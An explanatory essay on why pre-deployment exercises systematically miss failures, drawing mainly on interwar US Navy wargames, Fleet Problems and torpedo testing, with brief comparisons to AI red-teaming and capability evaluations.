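# Which failures pre-deployment exercises systematically miss: evidence from interwar wargames and AI testing

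## What is a pre-deployment exercise, and how can it miss a failure?

A pre-deployment exercise is a rehearsal or test meant to find failures before a force, plan or system goes into real use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how Prussian officers of the early 1800s fought mock battles on a table, with blue pieces for their own side and red for the enemy. Between 1923 and 1940, the US Navy held 21 large exercises at sea, called the Fleet Problems. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now test their models before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding on releases.

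An exercise that finds no failure is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure, because the failure may not exist or the exercise may have missed it. Lecture slides on software testing from George Mason University give the general rule that testing can show that failures are present but never that they are absent. Some misses happen by chance, but others result from how people design the exercise and will recur however often they run it.

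### Five kinds of exercise

*Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis* (Perla and Branting, 1986), a memorandum written for the US Navy, defines a wargame as a simulation of warfare without real forces, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that shape events and then respond to those events. The American writer Fletcher Pratt ran one as a party game in the late 1930s. *Wotan's Workshop* (McCue, 2005), a study of military experiments before the Second World War, describes how Pratt's guests lay on a ballroom floor among model ships, aimed a pointer at a target and wrote down their guess of the range in inches. An umpire, who ruled on what happened, then checked the shot with a tape measure. Pratt once set the German "pocket battleship" *Graf Spee* against several smaller ships. He expected the *Graf Spee* to win, but the smaller ships won both the game and, later, the real battle.

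In a live exercise, at sea or in the field, real forces move but the fighting is simulated. The US Army's 1941 manoeuvres in Louisiana and the Carolinas put hundreds of thousands of soldiers into mock battles, with thousands of umpires working from a rulebook. Perla and Branting reckon that a live exercise can cost several orders of magnitude more than a wargame on the same topic. A live exercise also has to run in real time, and it mostly measures how well people and equipment perform, whereas a wargame is used to explore why people decide as they do.

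A red team is a group of people or a set of programs that attacks a system or plan to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming a language model means talking to it in ways that might bring out wrong or harmful behaviour. In 2023 DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do, usually with tasks that the testers chose in advance. In 2025 several companies tested whether new models could help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies could not rule this out and released the models with additional safeguards.

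The scenario exercise, or tabletop exercise, needs the least equipment. *Definitions*, an online glossary from the Naval Postgraduate School, uses a description from the US standards agency NIST, in which participants meet in a room and discuss who would do what in an emergency that a facilitator presents. For example, a bank's computer staff might discuss how they would respond if intruders locked the customer accounts.

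### Who chooses, who rules, who interprets

These activities look very different, but each involves three jobs. Someone chooses the situations, a model or an umpire decides the results, and someone then says what the results mean.

The division is easiest to see in wargames. *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses* (Perla and Barrett, 1985) lists seven elements of a wargame. Three of them (objectives, scenario and data base) set the situations, two (models, and rules and umpires) settle the results, and one (analysis) covers the interpretation. The seventh is the players. In a test of an AI system, the system takes the players' place. Testers pick the tasks, a person or a program grades the answers, and the developer decides whether the grades are good enough.

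Each of the three jobs carries a good deal of power over the outcome. Perla and Barrett warn that a designer can mislead without meaning to. If a game gives players information that no commander could get in war, a weapon that depends on such information will look better than it is. Umpires may have even more latitude. In "free" Kriegsspiel, a later form of the Prussian game, the umpire hears both sides' plans and picks the winner from precedent, experience and judgement, with no rules for resolving battles. Thompson (1982), in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, an article on US naval practice, describes how analysts interpreting an exercise under pressure for quick results look only at the evidence for a hypothesis. Thompson adds that with more time they might have built an equally persuasive case against it.

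### A live exercise is also a model

McCue argues that a live exercise, whether in the field or at sea, is itself a model of war and deserves the same suspicion as a game, a computer simulation, or any other model. Real ships and soldiers make an exercise easier to trust, but the enemy is not real, the weapons do not kill, and some of the equipment may not exist yet.

A stand-in (McCue's word is "surrogate") replaces something that is dangerous, expensive or not yet available. For example, a bag of flour can stand in for a hand grenade, or a car for a tank in an army that has no tanks. An artificiality is any known difference between the exercise and the reality it represents. Stand-ins, safety rules, budgets and schedules all create artificialities.

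Thompson sorts naval artificialities by source. Some arise from simulating combat. When a missile nobody detected "hits" a ship, the crew feels no explosion, so they may never learn that they are under attack and may go on restricting their radar when a crew in real combat would have switched everything on. Others come from the scenario, such as when the officers in charge hurry the two sides into contact so that everyone gets some practice. Players create others through gamesmanship. For example, the commander of a battle group can sail it along the edge of the exercise area, knowing the rules forbid an attack from outside.

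The distortions make the defenders' task harder than in war in some ways and easier in others. Aircraft that the umpires have ruled destroyed still clutter the radar screen, but ships seldom use more than two missiles on one target, so their stocks last longer. Thompson could not say what the net effect was, and Perla and Branting quote an earlier judgement that there was no known way to adjust for such distortions accurately.

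McCue is more hopeful, with some reason. A very artificial exercise can still give the right answer if its artificialities don't affect what the answer depends on. His best example is a US Navy school that trained officers to direct fighter aircraft by radio. The "aircraft" were tricycles on a hangar floor, geared down and fitted with hoods that let the riders see only a few feet. One foot of floor represented one nautical mile, and the riders pedalled at speeds to match. Because distances and speeds were in proportion, the interceptions unfolded as they would in the air, and the trainees found useful departures from British doctrine. An artificiality does not always hide a failure, so one has to ask which failures, if any, each one could hide.

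McCue also distinguishes between experiments, demonstrations and explorations, which can look alike to an observer. In an *experiment*, a question has more than one possible answer, an event has more than one possible outcome, and the experimenters decide beforehand which answer each outcome would indicate. Dipping litmus paper into a liquid is an experiment because the paper can turn either of two colours and the chemist knows in advance what each would mean. If only one outcome is possible, or if nobody could tell the outcomes apart, the event is a *demonstration*. If people work out what the outcome means only afterwards, it is an *exploration*.

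McCue grants that all three can be worth doing, but they differ greatly in how well they reveal failures. A demonstration cannot reveal a failure that its designers assume won't happen. An exploration can reveal almost anything, including things nobody was looking for, but people can still explain away what they saw. Much red-teaming is exploration in this sense. A capability evaluation is closer to an experiment if the developer has said before the test which score would delay a release.

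### Four kinds of miss

An invented case illustrates how an exercise can miss a failure. A riverside hospital keeps its emergency generator in the basement, with a pump to keep out water. Every spring, the staff cut the mains supply for an hour to practise running on the generator. One autumn, a storm brings down the power lines and raises the river. The pump does not start, water reaches the generator, and the wards lose power.

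Perhaps the failure was *unimagined*, meaning that nobody thought of it. The planners prepared for a power cut but never considered that the storm that caused it might also flood the basement, so no drill included flooding and nobody tested the pump.

Perhaps the planners did think of a flood, but the failure was *unrepresented*, meaning that the drill could not show the pump failing. A hospital won't flood its basement for practice, so a coordinator reads "water in the basement" from a script, and under the rules of the drill the pump counts as working. In McCue's terms, this part of the drill is a demonstration.

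Suppose next that the planners improve the drill by filling the pit under the pump with tap water and switching the pump on. The pump's switch is worn and fails one time in twenty, but it works on the day of the drill. The failure was *untriggered*, meaning that it could have appeared in the drill but did not.

The switch might instead fail during the drill. A technician starts the pump by hand and notes it in the log. The managers read that the lights stayed on, record a success, and never replace the switch. In this case the failure was *unheeded*, meaning that it appeared during the drill but nobody acted on it.

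Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. For unimagined failures, the hospital needs planners with other experience, perhaps someone who has worked through a flood. For unrepresented failures, it needs a better stand-in for the river. More drills would help with untriggered failures. None of these remedies would help with unheeded failures, which require somebody with the duty and the money to fix what the drill reveals. Majumdar and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that red-teaming is only a performance unless an organisation tracks the findings, fixes them and checks the fixes.

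Software engineers use a related scheme. Slides from another George Mason University lecture list four conditions for observing a failure. The test must reach the faulty part of the program, the program must enter an incorrect internal state, that state must carry through to the output, and the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. If any condition is not met, the fault stays hidden. The scheme stops once the tester has seen the failure, so it does not cover unheeded failures. It also starts from a program that somebody has already written. The hospital's planners have no such text to work through, which is why imagination is a separate category.

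### Systematic and accidental misses

Let *p* be the probability that one run of an exercise exposes a given failure and leads someone to act on it. If the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the staff would replace the worn switch once they saw it fail, *p* is 1/20, and a single drill will miss the fault 95 times in 100. Twenty drills would all miss it with probability 0.36, and fifty with probability 0.08. This miss is accidental, and running more drills will eventually expose the fault. For the flood that exists only in the coordinator's script, *p* is zero, and the probability of a miss stays at 1 after any number of drills. This miss is systematic because the design of the exercise makes it likely, so repeating the exercise would not help.

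Three of the four kinds of miss can be either accidental or systematic. An untriggered failure is systematic if the switch sticks only in cold weather and the hospital always drills in spring. An unheeded failure is accidental if the page fell out of the log, but systematic if the report form covers only the lights. Whether an unimagined failure is systematic depends largely on whether the same people write the plan every year. An unrepresented failure is systematic almost by definition, because repeating an exercise with the same design cannot reveal it.

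McCue retells a real case from the strategist Herman Kahn. In German theory, each shot from a certain anti-aircraft gun had a 25 percent chance of hitting an aircraft, and a proving-ground trial produced the same figure. In the war, the chance was roughly one in 4,000. The trial had used picked crews and specially made fuzes that were too good to mass-produce. It had presented one aircraft at a time, always at a height that suited the gun, whereas Allied bombers flew twice as high. Two aircraft at once were enough to confuse the crew, because one man might measure the height of the first while another measured the speed of the second. The story is second-hand, McCue is unsure which gun it concerned, and the figures are round, but the explanation does not depend on them. A hundred more trials under the same conditions would have kept giving results near 25 percent and made the officers more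 confident.

This limit also applies to statistical methods. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a way to judge when they have tested enough, but the guarantee holds only if the test tasks are drawn from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs in a known way.

### The missing count

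It is tempting to collect notorious misses, see what they have in common, and conclude that exercises are bad at finding that sort of thing. The inference does not work. Suppose that a historian lists ten famous failures that military exercises missed, and that eight involve new enemy weapons and two involve supply. New weapons look like the blind spot. Now add the failures that the exercises found (the numbers are invented):

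| Type of failure | Found | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New enemy weapons | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Supply | 2 | 2 | 50% |

On these figures the exercises did much worse on supply, although new weapons fill most of the list. (With only four supply failures in all, even that would be a weak conclusion.)

The "found" column is the hard one to fill because when a hospital replaces a worn switch, no disaster follows and nobody writes about it. McCue mentions historians' dismay at how much information about the Fleet Problems has been lost or was never written down. For AI, Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well risk management works in practice, in part because incident reporting is lacking.

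McCue's tally of successful interwar experiments may overstate how reliable they were. He states that, among the experiments in his book, only the airman Billy Mitchell's trials against old battleships failed to hold up in the Second World War, but he chose the cases to be instructive and doesn't claim they are complete. The tally must also leave out the anti-aircraft trial, which appears in the same book and was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

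Even without a count, a single case can show that a particular exercise design could not detect a particular failure. The conditions of the gun trial, for example, are enough to explain why it could not have produced the wartime figure. Estimating how often real failures go undetected for this reason requires a record of the failures that exercises caught as well as the ones they missed.

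## What did the US Navy's interwar games and exercises foresee, and what did they miss?

The record of what the interwar US Navy's exercises found and missed is unusually full. Its officers spent two decades preparing for a war with Japan that then took place, and much of their paperwork survives. Vlahos (1980), in *The Blue Sword*, counted 318 recorded games from 1919 to 1941 at the Naval War College, the navy's school for experienced officers in Newport, Rhode Island. Of the 136 games that covered a whole campaign, 127 had Japan as the enemy.

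### How a War College game worked

In a game, two teams of student officers played against each other while the college's staff directed and umpired. The navy's code names were colours, with Blue for the United States, Orange for Japan and Red for Britain. Gaming filled most of the course. According to Vlahos, the class of 1932 spent 304 of its 326 days gaming.

Play began with a written "estimate of the situation". Each student stated the mission, compared the two fleets, listed what the enemy and then their own side might do, and only then chose a plan. Friedman (2017), in *Winning a Future War*, a history that draws on all the surviving games of the senior course, explains that the college told students to expect an enemy as professional as themselves. They had to work out that enemy's best moves before choosing their own.

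Students played a campaign as a "chart manoeuvre". Each player drew the intended track of some ships on tracing paper, and the staff copied all the tracks onto a master chart. Commanders whose forces were out of sight of each other sat in separate rooms and could communicate only by written message, with delays added for transmission and decoding. When opposing tracks came close enough for lookouts to see the other side, the director told the officers concerned and asked what they would do.

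If the fleets met in force, play could move to the floor of a large hall, where eight inches of tile represented 2,000 yards of sea. In the oral history interview *War Gaming History*, a witness remembers model ships made of lead, which snapped onto brass strips. Screens hid the fleets from each other until they came within sight. Each move covered three minutes of battle but could take an hour to work out.

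Gunfire needed the most arithmetic. Umpires looked up the normal effect of a ship's guns at a given range, then multiplied it by fractions for smoke, sun glare, a rolling deck or earlier damage. They expressed the result as a number of hits from 14-inch shells. A battleship could take 15 to 20 hits before it sank, a cruiser three to five, and a destroyer about one. If a battleship rated at 20 hits received five in one move, it lost 25 percent of its "life", which the umpires rounded down to 20 percent. They applied the penalty at the end of the move.

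At their longest, the rules ran to 160 pages, of which a quarter covered aircraft and about 3 percent covered submarines. Weapons could do only what the tables allowed, so a player could surprise the staff with a plan but not with a weapon.

### What the Fleet Problems added

The Fleet Problems tested similar ideas with real ships. A short U.S. Navy history compares the format to a football scrimmage between a Blue force and a Black force. In Fleet Problem IX, held in January 1929, Black had to attack the Panama Canal. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves proposed sending the carrier *Saratoga* on a high-speed run around Blue's seaward flank. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, Reeves came within 140 miles of the canal and launched 70 aircraft. They reached two of the locks at about seven in the morning and took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires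 ruled the locks destroyed.

The exercise showed that crews could get 70 aircraft off a deck and find the target, which no game on a tiled floor could have shown. The umpires had to estimate what the bombs would have done to the locks, because the exercise could not test that.

The games could follow a whole campaign, including the weeks of smaller fights before the main battle, whereas the Fleet Problems concentrated on the battle between the two fleets. The games could also include ships that nobody had built yet. According to Friedman, the college revised its rules every year using reports from the fleet, and umpires at sea worked from rules based on the college's. This exchange made the games more realistic, but it also made the games and the fleet exercises a poor check on each other's damage estimates, because any bomb that the tables overrated would look equally strong in Newport and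 at sea.

### What the navy learned about carriers

Officers had the least experience with aircraft carriers. The navy's first, the *Langley*, joined the fleet only at the end of 1924, and the first two large ones followed late in 1927. Friedman writes that until well after that, officers could base their ideas of how to use carriers only on the games.

Players found that even light bombs could wreck a flight deck, and the early rules assumed that a carrier damaged this way would need a shipyard and miss the rest of the campaign. In a 1930 Fleet Problem, two carriers also missed the main action after "losing" their decks. The navy therefore wanted decks that could be repaired quickly. In Friedman's view, without them it would have had no working carriers in the Pacific at some critical points in 1942 and 1943.

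Players also lost aircraft at an enormous rate in the games, and before the war the navy set up programmes to train enough pilots. In a game in about 1922, a student, Commander Roscoe MacFall, arranged the fleet in a circle instead of columns so that it could change direction without confusion and meet an attack from any side. The fleet had adopted the circle as a standard formation by 1930, and it later suited carriers very well.

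Friedman goes further and suggests that gaming was perhaps decisive in turning a battleship navy into the one that won the Pacific war. The argument rests largely on a comparison with British and Japanese officers, who were just as able and also had carriers but did not think through a long Pacific campaign. Friedman sees gaming as the most likely reason for the difference. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of the games because the three navies also differed in money, industry and geography.

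The navy did not absorb the whole lesson, either. Friedman acknowledges that the college never predicted carriers would replace battleships as the fleet's main ships. In 1939 and 1940, naval leaders still advocated a building programme that favoured battleships.

### The mock attack on Pearl Harbor

In 1938, during Fleet Problem XIX, the navy rehearsed an attack on its own base at Pearl Harbor. In the best-known version of the story, told in popular accounts such as Old Salt Blog's *When USS Lexington & USS Saratoga Attacked Pearl Harbor in 1932*, Admiral Ernest King sent aircraft from the *Saratoga* to show that the base was still vulnerable six years after an earlier mock attack.

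Later in the same exercise, aircraft from the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* made mock attacks on Mare Island and Alameda in California. The World War II Multimedia Database quotes an assessment that defending a coast against fast carrier raids was a problem "difficult of solution". The raid was unopposed, so although it gave the crews good practice in attacking, it provided no evidence of how well a defender might resist.

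The blog's claim that nobody except the Japanese was paying attention is too strong, because King afterwards suggested moving the carriers to the Scouting Force. The exercise showed that carriers could reach Hawaii and attack the base, but not whether a Japanese government would take the risk.

The War College games did not help with that question either. Friedman found no attack on Pearl Harbor in any surviving game and thinks the college's method discouraged one. Students had to weigh probable gains against probable losses, and a raid in which several carriers might be lost would have seemed not worth the risk. Japanese planners also thought they might lose several carriers, but they attacked anyway.

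### The 1933 game and the road to Manila

Until the mid-1930s, the American plan for a war with Japan began with the fleet rushing from Hawaii to the Philippines, then an American possession. The fleet would use a harbour there as a base from which to defeat the Japanese fleet and blockade Japan. Officers called this the "through ticket to Manila". The route ran past the Mandates, island groups that Japan had governed since the First World War and from which its aircraft and submarines could attack.

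The college played out such a dash in the spring of 1933. Captain Wilbur Van Auken, who ran its Research Department, analysed the result in the Naval War College's *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933). Ernest King, then a student, commanded Blue for most of the game. He had written his own plan but agreed to play a different one because his "did not fit well to make an interesting game".

Blue left Hawaii on 30 November in game time, turned south, and shook off Orange's submarines for a week. Orange then found the fleet and attacked with cruisers and destroyers on the nights of 10–11 and 14–15 December. Three of Blue's battleships were sunk or slowed to below 10 knots. Blue also lost the carrier *Ranger* and more than 30 destroyers, and 12 of its heavy cruisers were sunk, disabled or seriously damaged. Orange lost 14 cruisers and nearly three-quarters of its destroyers. Vlahos adds that only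 seven of Blue's battleships were undamaged. When play stopped, each commander thought he had the stronger fleet.

Van Auken considered what would happen to damaged ships after the battle. A torpedoed battleship can stay afloat while its pumps run, but it eventually needs a dry dock. Manila had one floating dock, designed for the much smaller battleships of 1907, and the harbours farther south had none. Pearl Harbor was more than 3,200 miles behind the fleet. Orange (Japan) could send its damaged ships home for repair, but those of Blue (the United States) would sink at anchor in the Philippines. A drawn battle would therefore leave Japan in control of the western Pacific.

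That conclusion came from the analysis, the last of the three jobs in any exercise, not from the players or the damage tables. A less curious analyst might have recorded a narrow Blue victory.

The president of the college sent Van Auken's analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer. By 1935 the plan had changed so that the fleet would advance island by island, seizing bases on the way. The army's chief of staff, Douglas MacArthur, had also signed a joint plan that no longer included relieving the Philippines. The Marines made landing on defended islands their main task.

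In the Hoover Institution webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman said that the Chief of Naval Operations reacted to the game by changing the plan. The book makes a weaker claim, that it is "difficult to avoid associating" the change with the game. The evidence is the timing and the fact that the analysis of the game survives in the war planners' own files. Those files show no other game material sent by the college to the Chief of Naval Operations.

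The danger had also appeared in earlier games. Van Auken wrote that Blue's losses matched those in games going back to 1927, and according to Vlahos, only ten Blue battleships were still afloat at the end of a 1928 game. The games had been showing for about six years that the dash would cripple the fleet, but the plan had not changed. The finding went unheeded until someone spelled out the consequence and sent it to the officer who could act on it.

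### Japan's long-range torpedo

Japanese cruisers and destroyers entered the war with a torpedo, later known in English as the Long Lance, that used pure oxygen instead of compressed air. It could travel much farther than any American torpedo. The US Navy expected mass torpedo attacks at night because they were common in its games, but it didn't expect the torpedo's range.

In the Hoover Institution webinar, Friedman said that the college did not know about the Japanese torpedoes. It knew little about Japanese ships in general. The US Navy learned only in 1936 that Japan had increased the speed of some of its battleships, and it remained unaware of the change in most of them. When the college lacked information on foreign aircraft, it usually gave them the performance of American types. American thinking about a Pacific war, as US Navy lieutenant Powers described it, also assumed that a battleship's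 guns outranged a torpedo.

The miss was systematic because an umpire who reads a torpedo's range from a table will never rule a hit beyond it, however many games the students play. The failure was *unimagined* rather than unrepresented. The game as written could not show it, but the staff could have changed the number in the table in a minute if anyone had suspected the torpedo's true range.

The staff did try out speculative weapons. Friedman mentions a radio-controlled torpedo, tested in a game in 1920, and a cruiser with a flight deck, which the navy never built. Both were weapons the United States might have acquired. The college never seems to have considered that Japan, unable to match American numbers, would look for special weapons to compensate. Yet the games assumed that Japan had to wear down a larger fleet before the main battle, which gave it an obvious reason to want a better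 torpedo.

### Night battles off Guadalcanal

American Marines landed on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, in August 1942. Two nights later, a Japanese column slipped past the Allied destroyers on watch near Savo Island, attacked two groups of ships in turn and sank four cruisers, while suffering little damage. Several more night battles followed. On 30 November, off Tassafaronga, an American force with a nearly perfect radar picture met a weaker group of Japanese destroyers. The Japanese sank one American cruiser and damaged three.

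The Japanese were usually better at night, but the Americans did not lose every fight, and they sometimes stopped a bombardment of the Marines even when they lost more ships. Powers notes that the two navies inflicted roughly equal damage on each other's warships over the whole campaign.

This happened even though some people had expected night attacks. All of Blue's damage in the 1933 game came from two night attacks. American naval intelligence had reported on Japanese night training, and Japan had opened its war with Russia in 1904 with a night attack on Port Arthur.

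Accounts differ on how much the US fleet practised at night. Friedman writes that it generally did not, for fear of fatal accidents that the public would not have accepted. Powers, drawing on other historians, describes night battle practice as an important part of training, in which ships searched for enemy battleships and attacked them before the main fleets met. Powers's account is more specific, and the two are compatible if Friedman's "generally" allows for set-piece drills. Neither describes crews rehearsing the kind of fighting that happened off Guadalcanal, where small groups of ships met suddenly at close range and had trouble identifying one another. Powers says the fleet's training never simulated such actions.

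The game board could not make up for this. In the Naval War College report, Van Auken wrote that there had been few occasions to study night actions on the board. He expected ships to have great difficulty telling friend from foe in a mêlée lit by searchlights and star shells, and doubted whether any rules could cover such a fight. Players also had an hour to settle three minutes of fighting, so they got no practice in deciding within seconds. Friedman considers the tempo of battle perhaps the greatest gap in the college's simulations.

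The general danger from Japanese torpedo attacks at night was *unheeded*. It appeared repeatedly in the games and in intelligence reports, but the fleet did too little about it. The small, close battle was *unrepresented*, because the game board was too slow to show it and the navy practised night fighting at sea only as part of a major fleet action.

Defeat in battle did not bring a quick correction either. Powers argues that the admirals off Guadalcanal made little effort to change how they fought, even after months of losses. Rear Admiral Norman Scott, a partial exception, studied the earlier battles, trained his ships for night fighting, and won off Cape Esperance in October. Friedman adds that many officers thought radar alone would solve the problem. Radar helped a great deal, but only after crews learned to combine it with a running plot of every ship's position.

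### The submarine war on merchant ships

On 7 December 1941, the US Chief of Naval Operations ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. This was one of the war's largest departures from what the Navy had rehearsed. The campaign destroyed most of Japan's merchant fleet, and by the end of it, in Powers's judgement, Japan could no longer wage offensive war.

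American planners had always meant to blockade Japan, but with surface ships. Under the rules they expected to follow, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and see to its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine can hardly do this and stay hidden, which is its main protection. The navy therefore trained submarine crews to attack battleships and other large warships. Reeves, who had led the mock raid on Panama, said in 1936 that no submarine would be sent against Japanese trade routes early in a war.

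The games followed the same policy. Friedman finds small-scale submarine attacks on shipping in some of them, but no large campaign. The idea of strangling an island nation by cutting off its trade was familiar. Blue tried this against Britain three years running in the college's largest annual game, and in several games of the 1930s it raided Japanese shipping to draw warships away from the main fleet. One series of games suggested that a submarine campaign against Japan would fail unless it was unrestricted. Officers of the time considered such a campaign entirely objectionable, and they assumed that powerful neutrals, above all the British Empire, would be watching.

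The failure was therefore *unrepresented*. Some submariners, including Hyman Rickover, later famous for the navy's nuclear submarines, thought unrestricted warfare was probable. But law and policy kept it out of training, so nobody found out beforehand what it would demand of crews and equipment. The submarine force took almost two years to become effective. Defective torpedoes and over-cautious captains also contributed to the delay.

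Powers considers the planners' assumptions reasonable, given the treaties and the importance that everyone attached to battleships. That is a fair judgement of the individuals, but they designed the exercises with a limit on their own side's conduct that the navy dropped within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Running a single game without that limit would have required very few resources.

### The kamikaze

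On 25 October 1944, off the Philippine island of Samar, a Japanese pilot deliberately crashed a fighter into the escort carrier *St. Lo*. The ship sank, and 114 of its crew died. Nasuti (2023), in *On the Verge of Breaking Down Completely*, identifies it as the first major Allied warship sunk by a kamikaze, as these suicide attacks became known. A month later, a single aircraft killed 15 sailors on the carrier *Essex* and wounded 44.

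Kamikaze attacks peaked during the battle for Okinawa, from April to June 1945. The Japanese planned ten massed raids there and flew 1,840 suicide sorties over the whole battle. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1946), American naval forces in the Pacific suffered almost twice as many casualties between February and the end of August 1945 as in any comparable earlier period. The article attributes the overwhelming majority of the losses, in both ships and people, to the kamikaze campaign.

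No War College game had included mass suicide attacks, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later called them the one thing the games had failed to foresee. Yet the college had access to several of the facts that led to the tactic. Game papers had an entry for the enemy's "racial characteristics", and Friedman told the Hoover Institution audience that Japan's was "fanatical bravery". The games had also shown that both sides would lose huge numbers of aircraft.

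American officers did not foresee that Japan would train few new pilots until 1944 and would not rest its experienced ones. They assumed Japan would respond to the expected losses as the United States did, by training more pilots. Once Japan's experienced pilots were dead, ordinary attacks on a well-defended fleet had little chance of success. According to Nasuti, Lieutenant Colonel Naomichi Jin, a Japanese air planner, said after the war that this was one reason for the change to suicide attacks, and that such attacks were also more accurate and more deadly. Friedman points out that under those conditions Japan lost fewer pilots in suicide attacks for a given amount of damage.

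The kamikaze was unimagined, but players could have reasoned their way to it. "Fanatical bravery" described how hard the Japanese would fight, but not what they would do when their pilots ran out. To predict the kamikaze, a player would have had to follow Japan's supply of pilots through several years of war and doubt that Japan was replacing them. American commanders missed the shortage even during the war. In October 1944, Admiral William Halsey took the main carrier force north in pursuit of Japanese carriers that were almost harmless for lack of trained pilots.

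The way the college handled the enemy contributed to this. Vlahos quotes lectures and student papers full of crude racial descriptions of the Japanese, but in the games themselves the Orange players were in effect Americans with Japanese ships and bases. Friedman reasonably counts this as a strength. Players asked what a sensible officer would do with a weaker fleet, and so arrived at night torpedo attacks and a strategy of attrition without any theory of national character. The same habit also made it natural to assume that Japan would train pilots as the United States did and would agree to peace terms once it was beaten.

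It is uncertain how much including kamikazes in the games would have helped. Friedman doubts that it would have changed play enormously, because massed air attacks were already common in the games and umpires could only guess how well a fleet's defences would stop them.

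## How did exercise rules and stand-ins teach false lessons?

In the 1920s, the US fleet staged a mock invasion of southern New England, with the army defending. According to an account in Time magazine, the fleet brought 75,000 troops, most of whom existed only on paper. One destroyer could represent a division of destroyers, and a company of infantry a regiment. Umpires decided which ships had sunk. Gunners fired blanks from small guns fixed to the big ones, because even practice torpedoes would have made the game too expensive. The conclusion afterwards was that a hostile fleet could not successfully invade that coast.

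That may have been true, but the evidence for it was umpires' judgements about a battle between largely imaginary armies. An exercise that misses a failure leaves people no more wrong than they were before, but a stand-in or a ruling can do more harm by producing results that look like evidence for something false.

### The practice torpedo

The US Navy's standard submarine torpedo at the start of the Pacific war, the Mark 14, carried a secret magnetic exploder. It was meant to sense a ship's steel and set off the charge beneath the hull, where an explosion does the most damage. The navy had few Mark 14s, and according to the Naval Undersea Museum, fear of using them up was one reason the navy never tested one with a live warhead before the war.

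For practice, crews replaced the warhead with a water-filled exercise head that contained no explosive or exploder. At the end of a run, the head expelled the water and the torpedo floated up for recovery. Crews also set the torpedo to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. A torpedo that ran too deep therefore looked the same as one that ran perfectly, since both went under the target. In McCue's terms, firing practice was a demonstration, because nobody could tell the outcomes apart.

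The navy checked torpedoes individually on a range in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island. A recollection published by the Destroyer History Foundation describes how staff fired them from a barge, checked that the magnetic exploder reacted to a simulated steel hull, and measured the depth with a very accurate recorder. But the recorder was inside an exercise head that had the same shape as the warhead and weighed less, so the staff were measuring the depth of a lighter torpedo than the one submarines would fire in war.

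The navy had one early warning. In May 1926, it fired two torpedoes with an earlier version of the magnetic exploder at the hulk of an old submarine. One blew the hulk in two, and the other passed beneath it without exploding. WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* describes these as the only live-fire tests. One failure in two shots is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent, so the navy learned almost nothing about the exploder's reliability and needed to run more tests.

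Captains in combat reported that torpedoes were running under ships without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons office, was slow to respond, and the submarine commander Admiral Charles Lockwood ran his own tests. The bureau's testers had measured a depth error of four feet in early 1942 and, according to Weapons and Warfare, blamed it on the lighter test heads. NavWeaps puts the error at ten feet, so the lighter heads may explain only part of it.

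The navy did not announce the ten-foot depth error until August 1942. In June 1943 it ordered captains to disable the magnetic exploder, which many had already been doing secretly once they were out of sight of land. It corrected the contact exploder, which fires when the torpedo strikes a hull, in September 1943. The repairs took 21 months of war, partly because the exploders were hard to judge while the torpedoes were running too deep. The faults were *unrepresented* in peacetime practice and also *unheeded* for some months after Pearl Harbor.

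### Captains who learned to hide

Peacetime training also made American submarine captains excessively cautious because, Powers writes, the navy overestimated how well ships and aircraft could hunt submarines. The captains practised slipping past escorts to attack battleships from under water, in exercises that credited the defenders with too much skill. In 1932, for example, after aircraft searched for submarines during Fleet Problem XIII, the navy concluded that submarines were clearly vulnerable to aircraft. An exercise without live bombs could show that an aircraft might find a submarine, but not how often it would then sink one.

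In the war, many captains stayed submerged with only the periscope above water. This made them harder to find, but it also meant they could search only within a radius of a few miles. Their commanders sent bulletins urging them to be bolder, with little effect. Eventually the commanders removed captains who sank too few ships over two patrols, because they had found no reliable way to identify good captains in advance.

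It is hard to say how much this caution reduced sinkings. By the end of 1943 captains had reliable torpedoes and good intelligence on Japanese shipping, and sinkings then rose steeply. Powers still considers the captains decisive, because intelligence could only bring a submarine to the right area, and its captain then had to find the ships and risk an attack. That is plausible, but the changes came too close together to separate their effects. Captains whose torpedoes did not explode also had good reason to be cautious, regardless of what the exercises had taught them.

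### The bombing of the *Ostfriesland*

In July 1921, American aircraft bombed the *Ostfriesland*, a former German battleship, off the coast of Virginia. The ship was motionless and had nobody on board. On the first day, according to McCue, aircraft dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds and scored 14 hits. Only three of the bombs that hit exploded. One of them, or a near miss that also exploded, caused several serious leaks.

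With no crew to pump or patch, the ship took on water all night and sat low by morning. The army then hit it with three 1,000-pound bombs, which did great damage but did not breach the hull. It then dropped six 2,000-pound bombs. Three hit or narrowly missed, and the ship soon sank. Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, the airman behind the trial, declared that air power had made battleships obsolete.

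Aircraft did sink battleships in the Second World War, but Mitchell's method of dropping heavy bombs in level flight over the target rarely hit a manoeuvring ship. American B-17s tried it against Japanese aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway in June 1942. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, curator Rob Doane explains that they dropped dozens of 600-pound bombs and hit nothing. Dive-bombers and torpedo aircraft succeeded because they could hit a ship turning at high speed.

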